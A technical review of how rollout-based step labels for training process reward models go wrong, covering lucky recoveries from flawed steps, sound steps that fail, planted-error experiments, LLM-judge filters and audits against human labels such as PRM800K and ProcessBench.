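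A single false alarm can mislabel many steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the convention of counting every step after the first error as incorrect. Under this convention, one chance failure at step 8 causes steps 8 to 15 to be labeled "wrong" even though they are all sound.

### Steps that pass on few successes

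A hard label discards the number of successes, so a step with one successful completion out of sixteen is treated the same in training as a step with sixteen. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) work out what the number of successes implies about v. They study PRMs for problems with images, using a public dataset of 3.17 million steps, each labeled by applying the one-success rule to 16 completions.

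Their analysis is a Beta-Binomial model. It assumes that v varies across steps according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Given v, the number of successes k in K independent completions follows the binomial distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of v after the count is known:

v before sampling ~ Beta(a, b)

v after k successes in K ~ Beta(a + k, b + K − k)

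Li and colleagues choose a cut-off τ and call a step unreliable if v is below it. They prove that the probability that a step is unreliable falls with every additional success, for any a, b and τ. This is because one more success multiplies the density at each v by a constant times v/(1 − v), which grows with v, so probability moves from values below τ to values above it.

With K = 16, τ = 0.2 and a uniform prior on v (a = b = 1), the probability that v is below 0.2 is 88% after one success, 69% after two, 24% after four and 0.3% after eight. Among the steps that pass, those with a single success are therefore the least reliable.

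"Unreliable" here means only that v is low, and a sound step on a hard problem also has a low v. Among steps with exactly one success in eight, 92% are flawed in the easy set above, but only 3% are in the hard set. To connect the count to correctness, Li and colleagues also assume that the probability an ideal PRM assigns to a step being correct equals the step's chance of passing, 1 − (1 − v)^K. The proof about counts doesn't depend on this assumption, but any conclusion about flawed steps does.

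Their experiments test the idea indirectly, by training PRMs on different selections of the data and scoring them on VisualProcessBench, a set of 26,950 steps with human labels. The measure is an F1 score over individual steps, which differs from ProcessBench F1. With one eight-billion-parameter model and a quarter of the solutions, the results were:

| Solutions selected | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.4 |
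| Lowest average soft labels | 64.2 |
| Both passing and failing steps | 64.7 |
| Highest soft labels among passing steps | 62.8 |
| Mixed labels and high soft labels among passing steps, combined | 65.5 |

Training on all the data gave 65.1. The second and third rows are the most relevant comparison for low counts. Both selections contain a similar share of "wrong" labels (12.6% and 11.0%), but passing steps in the low-scoring selection tend to have fewer successes, and the PRM trained on it did half a point worse. This matches the prediction, though the difference is small and the two selections may differ in other ways. Selecting only for high soft labels did worse than selecting at random, perhaps because such solutions contain few failing steps to learn from.

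Changing the threshold tests the idea more directly. Labelling steps with one or two successes as wrong should improve the PRM if most of them are flawed, but F1 on the full dataset fell from 65.1 with one required success to 64.3 with two and 63.0 with three. Soft labels gave 61.5. The order was the same for a second model. Zhang and colleagues also found the one-success rule best in a similar test on text problems. Li and colleagues conclude that steps with low counts include both flawed steps and sound steps on hard problems, so a stricter threshold mislabels the sound ones. They prefer to leave out solutions with many low counts rather than reverse the labels.

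Some direct evidence suggests that a lone correct answer among many attempts deserves suspicion, but it concerns whole solutions rather than individual steps. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a manual check of competition problems on which a model's majority answer was wrong but one of its 256 attempts gave the right answer. An estimated 30% of those lone correct answers came from incomplete or incorrect reasoning, compared with 8% of correct answers overall. The rate was also 30% on the hardest of five difficulty levels, so difficulty may account for much of the gap.

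Li and colleagues also show a geometry solution in which six of the nine steps passed with one success in sixteen each, although several of them contain plain mistakes about the given lengths. The problem offers four possible answers, so some of those successes may have been guesses. Answer options probably raise v in general. In their dataset, the average soft label is 0.85 for the multiple-choice version of one geometry collection and 0.57 for the open-ended version. A completer that guessed among four options would have v = 0.25, and the one-success rule with sixteen completions would pass 99% of its steps, sound or flawed.

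A PRM can also learn from the counts. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), by the same group, trains a PRM to predict a Beta distribution for v at each step, so that one success in sixteen is treated as an uncertain observation rather than an exact target of 0.0625. In best-of-16 tests, this PRM selected correct answers 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more often than one trained on soft labels, averaged over four benchmarks for each of four base models. Part of the gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps. The paper claims only that the new training preserves the standard PRM's ability to find faulty steps, which is plausible because the distribution still describes v.

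## How individual steps come to be mislabelled

If a completer succeeds one time in ten after a flawed step, it helps to know how the successful completions got past the flaw, because a filter that catches one kind of lucky completion can miss another.

### How flawed steps pass

Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 15 pencils and shares the pencils equally among 9 classes. Each class gets 20, since 12 × 15 = 180 and 180 ÷ 9 = 20. A solution begins with the flawed step "12 × 15 = 170, so there are 170 pencils." A completion that builds on 170 and makes no further mistake gets about 18.9 pencils per class, so it fails. These five completions reach 20 anyway:

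| Route | Text of the completion |
|---|---|
| Open correction | Wait, 12 × 15 is 180, not 170. Then 180 ÷ 9 = 20. |
| Silent recalculation | Each class gets 180 ÷ 9 = 20 pencils. |
| Cancelling error | Each class gets 170 ÷ 9 = 20 pencils. |
| Guess | 170 ÷ 9 is about 18.9. The options are 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the answer must be 20. |
| Faulty result never used | 12 boxes among 9 classes is 4/3 of a box each, and 4/3 × 15 = 20. |

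In the silent recalculation case, the completer writes eight completions from the step "12 × 15 = 170". Seven divide 170 by 9 and answer 18 or 19, while one continues from 180, the correct product, without comment. Because that completion's answer matches the reference, the labelling program gives the step a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.125. The program does not check which number the completion used. The PRM then trains on the false step with the label "correct".

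*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* identifies such repairs as a source of false positives. To correct for them, it divides the success probability after the step by the success probability from the problem alone. If the completer solves the pencil problem from scratch seven times in eight, the ratio here is 0.125 / 0.875, or about 0.14, which shows that the step lowered the chance of success. But the ratio also falls after a sound step that leads the completer into difficult work.

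Other remedies inspect the completions, but each misses some cases. Xie and colleagues use an LLM judge to find completions that explicitly revise or negate the labelled step, and count those as failures. The judge should catch the open correction but could easily miss the silent recalculation, because it never mentions that 170 is wrong. *GLoRe* uses a string check that requires a completion to use the step's result. This removes the silent recalculation and the 4/3 method but accepts the open correction, whose text contains "170". The cancelling error and the guess pass both filters because they build on 170 and never revise it.

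Open corrections do occur in real rollouts. When Xie and colleagues applied their filter with a seven-billion-parameter judge, the labels' F1 score against PRM800K's human labels rose by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on the completer. Li and colleagues also attribute the few successes after low-scoring steps to incidental causes such as later self-correction.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts continuations after a planted error into those that correct the error, those that follow it and those that "bypass" it, meaning they don't use the faulty result. In its biology example, the planted step confidently names the Golgi apparatus as the cell's main site of energy production. A model that bypasses this step carries on reasoning about mitochondria, the right answer.

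The evidence for the other two routes is weaker. Guessing is very likely on multiple-choice problems. Soft labels are higher on average for these problems, but that average doesn't separate guesses from other successes. Errors that cancel out are plausible wherever right answers come with flawed reasoning, but the experiments below don't count them separately.

### How sound steps fail

An account holds £1,000 and grows by 3% a year for 30 years, which gives £2,427.26. A solution starts with "After one year the account holds £1,030." This is correct, but a completer that works year by year still has 29 multiplications to do. If it gets each one right 92% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its success probability is 0.92^29, or about 0.09. There is then a 47% chance that all eight completions fail and the step gets a hard label of 0.

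A correct statement of the balance after 25 years leaves only five multiplications. Each rollout from there succeeds with probability 0.92^5, or 0.66, so eight rollouts almost never all fail. The early statement is also sound, but it is far more likely to be labelled flawed because more work follows it.

The best-documented reason for false negatives is that the completer fails at the work remaining after a sound step. *GLoRe* gives an example in which sound steps led a model to a division it couldn't do. *SCAN* (2025) attributes label noise mainly to the completer's limitations, and *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about correct steps from which the completer can't finish the solution within a limited number of rollouts.

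Yang and colleagues also had two completers, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, label the same 1,000 solutions. The hard labels agreed on 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. Validity doesn't depend on the completer, so one of the two labels is wrong at each of the other 21%, and the two error rates must average at least 10.5%. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the disagreements are false negatives.

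An unfamiliar approach can have the same effect as a long calculation. Another solution to the savings problem might begin by adding 30 × log 1.03 to log 1,000. This is sound and much shorter, but a small completer that handles logarithms badly may never convert the result to an amount in pounds. The risk is probably greatest when a different model wrote the solution, since the completer must continue from steps it would rarely choose. This explanation is plausible, and *GLoRe* gives a similar example involving division, but the effect of unfamiliarity is hard to separate from the difficulty of the remaining work.

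A completion can also reach its length limit before it gives a final answer, which leaves nothing to compare. Developers normally set this limit in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Long-reasoning models are more likely to reach it. In Yang and colleagues' data, the average solution length rises from 2,339 tokens on GSM8K to 12,908 on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. Labelling nearly a million steps with eight completions each took them about 23,040 GPU-hours, which is a strong reason to keep the limit low. Early steps would be affected most because their completions are longest. Models can also get stuck in repetitive loops on hard tasks. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* when the models always chose the most likely next token. It is unclear how many false negatives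 come from cut-off completions.

Even a completion that solves the problem correctly can count as a failure. A crude answer checker might reject "£2427.26" because the reference answer has a comma, or the reference might be £2,356.57 because someone calculated 29 years of interest instead of 30. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, found both kinds of problem in a sample of 200 GPT-4 solutions that they had identified as containing incorrect reasoning on school-level word problems. Some questions had ambiguous or wrong reference answers, and some solutions reached the right answer but did not give it in the required format. After they removed such cases, only 74 genuine errors remained. The share of false errors was so high partly because GPT-4 rarely fails on easy problems, so faulty questions make up more of its apparent failures.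 The same would be true of any strong completer on an easy dataset.

The rate is much lower across all solutions. Zheng and colleagues dropped cases from ProcessBench where sound reasoning came with an answer marked wrong, and these made up under 1% of solutions, mostly at olympiad level. The annotators may have misjudged some of them. Where the reference answer really is wrong, though, every step of a sound solution is likely to fail, even with more completions or a stronger completer, while a solution that repeats the reference's mistake will pass.

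The convention of labelling every step after the first error as wrong is also risky in long reasoning, because the step that repairs the error and the sound steps after it become false negatives. Yang and colleagues instead have their LLM judge mark a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and as right if it corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach.

### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

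Hard labels treat a correct final answer as evidence of sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team tested this assumption. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, randomly chose some with correct answers, and checked the reasoning by hand. Zheng and colleagues, from the same team, give a second count from ProcessBench, which covers twelve models.

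| Source of problems | Flawed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Flawed, twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 11.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 43.4% | 51.8% |

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured reasoning errors behind correct answers to grade-school problems in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. Zheng and colleagues believe they were the first to show that such errors become more common on harder problems. They found this trend in all twelve models, and no model was much worse than the rest.

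The exact percentages are less certain than the trend. The ProcessBench figure for GSM8K comes from only 7 flawed solutions in 200, so it doesn't differ meaningfully from 5.1%. ProcessBench's labels are also less certain for the hardest problems. Both counts come from the same research group and use similar standards.

These rates are per solution, so they don't give the false-positive rate of step labels. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to Omni-MATH problems and 400 have the right answer. At 43.4%, about 174 of the 400 contain an error. The 600 solutions with wrong answers also contain errors, so there are about 774 first errors in total. The false-positive rate for first errors is 22% if only the 174 in solutions with right answers are labelled sound, and 100% if all 774 are. The manual inspection covered only solutions with right answers, so it can't narrow this range.

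Flawed steps can still be labelled correct when the solution reaches the right answer. If a solution has an error at step 3 but ends in the right answer, its remaining steps show that the answer is reachable from step 3. When the same model writes the completions, some of them will probably reach it in a similar way. The problem is even clearer at the last step, which passes whatever reasoning came before because the prefix already contains the right answer and almost every completion repeats it.

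A flawed step in a wrong solution can also be labelled as sound, because a completion from it can reach the reference answer by another faulty argument, and the program counts that completion as a success. Such a completion does less harm after a sound step, because the hard label it produces is correct anyway.

Some of these errors need no repair. ProcessBench's annotators also count a missing justification as an error, for example when a solution claims without proof that a certain arrangement gives the maximum. If the claim is true, a completion can rely on it, make no mistakes and reach the right answer. The step is then labelled correct even though the annotators count it as an error. Errors like this may be more common on olympiad problems, where proof matters more, but the published rates don't separate them from false statements.

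### Planting an error and counting recoveries

Researchers can measure recovery more directly by inserting a wrong step into a sound solution and letting a model continue. They usually do this to test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer, but the set-up is almost the same as a rollout from a flawed prefix. Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). According to Yee and colleagues' summary, models could still reach the right answer after the researchers cut the reasoning short or introduced errors.

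Yee and colleagues took correct solutions to word problems by three models from 2023 and 2024, changed a number in an essential calculation, deleted everything after it and had the same model continue. They checked by hand that the planted error would lead to a wrong answer if the model simply built on it. This excludes cases where the faulty result makes no difference. In one experiment, they added either 1 or 101 to the correct number. On GSM8K, the models recovered at these rates:

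| Model | Error of 1: recovered | Of all cases, with visible repair | Error of 101: recovered | Of all cases, with visible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 51% | 98% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 3% | 90% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 3% | 79% | 7% |

A repair counts as visible here if the model writes that it made a mistake, redoes the calculation or gives the correct value straight after the wrong one. Yee and colleagues call these recoveries "faithful". Because the category includes repairs that don't mention the mistake, GPT-4's 51% is an upper limit on explicit corrections. In the remaining recoveries, the right number appears later without explanation, or after incoherent text. Nearly all of Claude 3 Opus's recoveries are of this kind, and a judge that checks for explicit corrections would probably miss most of them.

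The models wrote only one continuation per planted error, always choosing the most likely next token, so these recovery rates aren't hard-label rates, but they do put bounds on them. If r is the average success probability over a set of flawed steps, the share that pass with eight completions lies between r and 1 − (1 − r)^8. It is r if the completer always recovers from some errors and never from the others, and 1 − (1 − r)^8 if every error has the same success probability. For errors of 1, the false-positive rate is therefore between 32% and 95% for Llama 3 70B and at least 79% for GPT-4. These bounds assume that random sampling would leave the average recovery rate unchanged.

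Recovery also depends on where the error appears. With small random errors planted in GSM8K solutions, GPT-4 recovered in 95% of cases when the error was a miscopied number, since the correct number was still in the text. It recovered from 79% of new miscalculations, but from only 26% when the wrong result appeared a second time later in the solution. Completions that start right after the first error are therefore more likely to repair it than completions that start after a later step has repeated it. The first "wrong" label would then come after the step where it belongs, as in the bakery example.

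Recovery also depends on factors unrelated to the mathematics. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten random non-numerical characters before the error, Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%. They suggest that the typos made further mistakes seem more likely. An instruction to notice and fix mistakes raised the rate only to 77%. A developer could therefore change a flawed step's label by changing the prompt or the number of typos in the surrounding text.

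### Models trained for long reasoning

Newer reasoning models write long private notes, often called thinking, before they answer, and many of them check and revise their work. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tests them by inserting an unhelpful thought at the start of the thinking and comparing accuracy with and without it. Phan and colleagues use a similar method with arithmetic errors. They had GPT-5 start a solution, make a mistake at the earliest plausible calculation and stop. An open reasoning model then continued the thinking and answered.

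In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The planted thought contains the false sum 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model continues from it with ten eggs left and concludes that she earns $20. After the thinking ends, the model writes that 3 + 4 = 7, finds nine eggs left and answers $18, without mentioning the earlier error. A labelling program that compares final answers would label the false sum correct.

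The table shows how often each model ended its thinking with a wrong conclusion but still gave the right final answer. The first three are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Silent recovery, GSM8K | Silent recovery, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 55% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 77% | 58% |
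| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 74% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 6% or 11% (the paper gives both) |

The DeepSeek models corrected the error within their thinking in under 6% of GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of MATH500 cases. Phan and colleagues call these corrections explicit, but they count every case where the thinking ends in the right answer, so some corrections may be unannounced too.

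Phan and colleagues considered two other explanations for the silent recoveries. One is that the models had memorised the answers from their training data, so they could reach the right answer from any prefix of a familiar problem. But the models also recovered on new problems that GPT-5 made by changing the names and numbers. The other is that the models ignored the earlier reasoning and solved the problem afresh. When the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model still recovered in 67% of GSM8K cases. Whichever explanation is right, a rollout-based method would still label the flawed step as correct.

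Experiments with planted errors probably overstate how often models recover from their own mistakes. In Phan and colleagues' control runs on GSM8K, without planted errors, the models seldom reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking. When they did, they still gave the right answer only 5% to 11% of the time. These models can easily fix a simple slip like 3 + 4 = 6, but a mistake that remains at the end of their own thinking is likely to be one they can't detect. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent corrections in ordinary model solutions and found none, apart from cases where the model had probably seen the problem in training.

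Recoveries may still be frequent during labelling despite both results, because a developer samples several new completions immediately after the flawed step, often before the error has spread and sometimes with a different model from the one that made it. Phan and colleagues found that stopping the thinking right after the planted error raised the rate of silent recovery on GSM8K from 55% to 67% for the smallest DeepSeek model and from 74% to 80% for the largest. The gain in Xie and colleagues' filtered labels is better evidence about natural errors, because it comes from rollouts on PRM800K's model-written solutions.

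### Whether stronger completers recover more often

A stronger completer should be able to repair more errors, but the experiments only loosely support this. In Yee and colleagues' tests with errors of 1, GPT-4 had the highest recovery rate on all four sets of word problems. Of the other two models, Claude 3 Opus recovered more than twice as often as Llama 3 70B on GSM8K but slightly less often on SVAMP (58% compared with 62%). The planted errors also differed between models, because each model continued its own solutions.

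The DeepSeek models' silent correction rate rises clearly from 8 to 14 billion parameters, then drops slightly at 32 billion. The drop may not be real, since the silent rates leave out corrections made within the thinking. But Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the four models, recovered from at least 87% of the planted errors on MATH500, counting both kinds of correction. Its training seems to matter more than its size. It also makes its corrections in a different place from the DeepSeek models, which affects whether a filter can find them.

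A further experiment suggests that recovering from errors is partly separate from mathematical skill. Phan and colleagues computed the average difference between models' internal activity when they had silently recovered from an error and their activity on ordinary correct solutions. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activity while it worked raised its accuracy after planted GSM8K errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. These runs used random sampling, unlike the earlier ones. The same flawed prefixes had very different chances of success, even though the model had no extra training.

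Phan and colleagues tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters. They planted only arithmetic errors, although they also tested recovery on BIG-Bench Mistake, an existing set of flawed solutions to various logical reasoning tasks. Their results therefore don't show how often much larger models recover from conceptual mistakes in mathematics. A developer can't infer a completer's recovery rate from its size or benchmark scores alone, but could estimate it directly, at least for particular kinds of error, by planting those errors in a few hundred sound solutions and sampling completions from the altered versions.

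## Rollout labels compared with human labels

Experiments with planted errors measure how often a completer recovers from mistakes that a researcher chose. Measuring how often rollout labels are wrong on ordinary solutions requires people to judge the steps and compare their judgments with the labels. Several research groups have done this, but some counted individual steps and one counted whole solutions, so their results may differ less than they appear to.

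### Agreement on grade-school problems

Wang and colleagues checked Math-Shepherd's method on 160 steps from solutions to GSM8K training problems. They labelled the steps by hand, then had LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters complete the solution from each step. With the largest model and four completions per step, the hard labels agreed with the hand labels on 86% of steps. The 13-billion-parameter model, also with four completions, agreed on 85.0%, or one or two fewer steps.

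Two methods that need less computation were less accurate than completions. One marks a step as correct if its number matches a number in a reference solution, which gave 75.0% accuracy. The other looks for a match between the step and the reference solution, using a model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 61.3% with a small model and 75.6% with LLaMA2-13B. Completions therefore add information beyond matching, at least on these problems.

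The check covered only 160 steps, so sampling error alone gives the 86% a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 91%. The problems are also easy, and none come from MATH, whose problems account for about 270,000 of the roughly 440,000 solutions in Math-Shepherd's training data. Wang and colleagues did not audit the completer that labelled that data, LLemma-7B with K = 8. They measured the 86% using a much larger model with half as many completions.

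Wang and colleagues had also trained the completers on the problems in the audit. The 160 steps come from the GSM8K training set, and the completers were trained on MetaMATH, an expanded version of the GSM8K and MATH training sets. When they trained the 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without the audited problems, its labels were markedly further from the human ones. They conclude that a completer should be trained on the questions in advance. That is possible for a fixed training set, but a developer who labels solutions to new problems should expect lower agreement.

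Agreement fell when K rose above 4, in tests with up to 256 completions. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to false positives, which the formula for passing steps predicts on easy problems. The soft labels moved closer to the human labels as K grew.

Havrilla and colleagues checked 257 GSM8K steps and found higher agreement, at 94%. Their string check removes some recoveries, which may explain part of the difference. The two samples may also have contained different shares of flawed steps. Both teams labelled the steps themselves, and neither result shows how accurate the labels are on problems that are hard for completers.

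### Agreement on competition problems

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels on a subset of the PRM800K test set, which consists of solutions to MATH problems. They used seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family, four of them specialised in mathematics. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, much lower than on GSM8K. They don't give the size of the subset or the number of completions used in this audit, though they labelled their training data with K = 8.

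Larger models did not produce better labels. The 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model agreed with the human labels on 63.1% of steps, while a 1.5-billion-parameter math model without instruction tuning agreed on 65.5%. Xie and colleagues also found that the labels deviated substantially from human labels regardless of the sampling budget.

PRM800K's labels are careful human judgments, and some of the disagreement probably comes from labellers' mistakes or from steps they rejected as unreasonable. But the two sets of labels disagree on more than a third of the steps, which is too many to blame mainly on the labellers without evidence.

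In a second audit using the same human labels, *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* sampled 1,000 steps from PRM800K to choose a threshold for its method, EpicPRM. The threshold applies to the ratio of the success probability after a step to the success probability from the problem alone. Any ratio above zero means that at least one completion succeeded, so ordinary hard labeling would mark the step "correct".

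In the audit, some steps that people had marked wrong had a ratio above zero, which confirms that false positives occur. Human-approved steps became more common as the ratio rose, and the EpicPRM team chose 0.5 as its threshold. The false product in the pencil example has a ratio of 0.14, so it falls below the threshold. The team also observed that some sound steps slightly lower the chance of success, perhaps because they take an unconventional route. A threshold of 0.5 accepts these steps but rejects a sound step that halves the chance of success.

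The estimates behind the ratio are weighted success rates, in which each completion's weight depends on how predictable its text was to the completer. As published, the formula gives more weight to less predictable completions, although the weights are meant to represent the probability of sampling each completion. Random sampling already produces likely completions more often, so it is unclear whether the weights improve the estimate.

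The team reports that any threshold between 0 and 1 would separate sound from flawed steps better than the one-success rule does. It publishes the counts only as a bar chart and gives no accuracy, false-positive rate or false-negative rate, so the audit shows that flawed steps pass but not how often.

### Discounting completions that repair a step

Xie and colleagues use their LLM judge to reclassify a successful completion as a failure if it repairs the step being labelled. The judge receives the problem, the earlier steps, the step itself and the rest of the completion. It writes a short analysis and a verdict on whether the step is correct. The program then computes the hard label as usual.

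The table shows how two judges, general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, affected agreement with the PRM800K labels. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1, in per cent.

| Completer | No judge | 7B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5 / 69.8 | 66.9 / 73.1 | 66.9 / 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5 / 65.0 | 69.1 / 71.7 | 70.6 / 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6 / 67.4 | 67.2 / 72.6 | 68.4 / 73.2 |
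| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5 / 67.1 | 69.3 / 72.9 | 70.3 / 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0 / 52.1 | 68.2 / 68.5 | 71.0 / 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0 / 55.1 | 67.8 / 68.7 | 68.4 / 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1 / 54.9 | 66.7 / 68.0 | 67.2 / 63.4 |

Both measures improved for every completer. The gains were largest for the three general-purpose models, whose F1 rose by 13 to 16 points with the smaller judge, compared with 3 to 7 points for the mathematical models. This may be because general-purpose models repair more mistakes, or repair them more openly. The best combination still disagreed with the human labels on 29% of steps.

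Detecting open repairs may not account for the whole gain. The judge's main goal is to decide whether the step itself is correct, and its instructions ask it to check the mathematics as well as look for revisions. It may therefore reject a false step even when the rollout recovers through a silent recalculation or a lucky guess. The experiment doesn't include a judge that reads only the step, so it can't separate the benefit of detecting repairs from the benefit of a second opinion.

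The hard label also limits what the judge can do, because a step stays "correct" unless the judge rejects every successful completion. If the judge recognises 90% of repairs and its mistakes are independent, a flawed step with one successful completion loses its "correct" label 90% of the time, but one with seven loses it only 48% of the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). Flawed steps can therefore still be labelled "correct" when the completer recovers often.

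If a sound step in a hard problem has only one successful completion, one mistaken verdict by the judge changes the step's label to "wrong". A sound step with several successes is safer, but not as safe as it would be if the verdicts were independent, because the judge reads the same step each time and may misunderstand it in the same way.

### Which steps the F1 score describes

The F1 in this audit is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class of steps, and it differs from ProcessBench F1. For flawed steps, precision is the share of "wrong" labels that belong to flawed steps, and recall is the share of flawed steps labeled "wrong". For sound steps, the definitions are the same but use "correct" labels and sound steps.

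Xie and colleagues don't say whether they compute precision for sound or flawed steps. They write that the judge raises precision without sacrificing coverage of correct steps, which suggests sound steps, but their numbers fit only flawed steps.

Let A be the accuracy and h the share of all steps that both the human label and the rollout label place in the F1 class. Every disagreement is either a missed member of the class or a false alarm, and together these make up 1 − A of the steps, so

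F1 = 2h / (2h + 1 − A)

h = F1 × (1 − A) / (2 × (1 − F1))

F1 must describe flawed steps, assuming that Xie and colleagues used the same completions with and without the judge, as their method implies. The judge can only turn successes into failures, so it can only change a hard label from "correct" to "wrong". If F1 described sound steps, h would be the share of steps that are sound and labelled correct, and the judge could not increase it. But h rises for all seven completers with both judges. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rises from 0.21 without a judge to 0.35 with the smaller one. F1 also cannot be an unweighted average of the scores for the two classes, because that average can never exceed the accuracy, and many of the published values do.

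The same calculation shows which labels were right. The next table gives two groups as shares of all steps, before and after the smaller judge's corrections.

| Completer | Flawed and labelled wrong | Sound and labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40% → 45% | 26% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 31% → 39% | 35% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37% → 43% | 28% → 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 34% → 41% | 32% → 28% |
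| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21% → 35% | 40% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 24% → 35% | 37% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 22% → 35% | 41% → 31% |

Before correction, the general-purpose completers correctly label more of the sound steps than the mathematical completers do, but fewer of the flawed steps. These differences largely cancel out, so accuracy varies by less than six points across the seven models. The trade-off matches the earlier prediction that a completer that succeeds more often produces fewer false negatives and more false positives.

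The judge also introduced errors, even though F1 rose. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the completer, it corrected the labels of flawed steps making up 13% of the subset and wrongly changed the labels of sound steps making up 6%. Across the seven completers, 29% to 42% of the labels that the smaller judge changed had been right. Xie and colleagues call the method a high-precision filter, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The share of changes that were wrong was lower for the larger judge with six of the completers and about the same with the seventh.

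The F1 score for sound steps, computed from the same numbers, falls with the smaller judge for five of the seven completers, for example from 60% to 57% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The correction makes flawed steps easier to find but also produces more false negatives.

The shares also limit how many steps in the subset can be flawed. At least 45% must be, because with one completer that many steps are both flawed and labelled wrong after correction. No more than 59% can be, because with another completer 41% are sound and labelled correct. Giving every step the more common label would therefore be right for between 50% and 59% of steps. The uncorrected rollout labels do only a little better, at 61% to 67%.

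Xie and colleagues do not report false-positive or false-negative rates. Calculating them would require the exact number of flawed steps in the subset.

### The position of the first "wrong" label

Many training sets cut a solution at its first "wrong" label, so it is useful to check whether that label is in the right place. *SCAN* did this on ProcessBench by sampling eight completions per step and treating the first step with no successful completions as the rollout method's first "wrong" label.

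The team reported a "noise ratio" of 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The appendix that gives these figures doesn't define the ratio, but elsewhere the team calls a solution, including an error-free one, clean when the rollout position and the human position match and noisy when they differ. The ratio is therefore almost certainly the share of noisy solutions, not the share of mislabelled steps.

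A noise ratio above 50% is compatible with step labels that are mostly right, because a solution can count as noisy on the basis of one bad label. If the first "wrong" label in a ten-step solution comes one step late, the solution is noisy even though only one of the labels up to that point is mistaken. If a solution needs eight correct labels and each is wrong 9% of the time, independently of the others, about 53% of such solutions will be noisy. At the 14% error rate in Wang and colleagues' audit, the figure would be 70%.

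Rollout labels are still poor training data when training depends on the position of the first error. Zheng and colleagues count 1,179 ProcessBench solutions, or 35%, with no error. A program that marked every step correct, without sampling anything, would label these solutions correctly and the rest incorrectly, giving a noise ratio of 65%. The rollout labels' noise ratio is 9 points lower than this with Llama and 13 points lower with Qwen.

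The position can be wrong in two ways:

- Early location means that the first "wrong" label comes before the first real error, or appears in a solution with no error. At least one sound step has failed, so this is a false negative.
- Late location means that the first "wrong" label comes after the first real error, or never comes. The flawed step has passed, so this is a false positive.

These categories don't directly give error rates for steps. The comparison stops once a sound step fails, so it doesn't show whether the later flawed step would have passed. In the earlier calculation with ten sound steps followed by a flawed one, the flawed step passed 57% of the time. But a sound step would already have failed in 45% of solutions, so late location would occur in only 31%. The share of late locations can therefore greatly understate how often flawed steps pass.

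Solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning explain only part of the noise. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that ProcessBench contains about 521 of them, or 15% of its solutions. Even if the completers had missed the error in all of them, at least 36 points of Qwen's 51.8% and 40 points of Llama's 56.2% would still come from error-free solutions or solutions with wrong answers.

### Early and late labels by difficulty

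To explain the noise, *SCAN* measured how often each completer solved each problem from the beginning. It sampled 16 solutions per problem and recorded the share that reached the reference answer. The paper calls this share "self-confidence", although the model doesn't state or estimate any confidence. In the notation used earlier, the share estimates V(p, C) when the prefix p contains only the problem.

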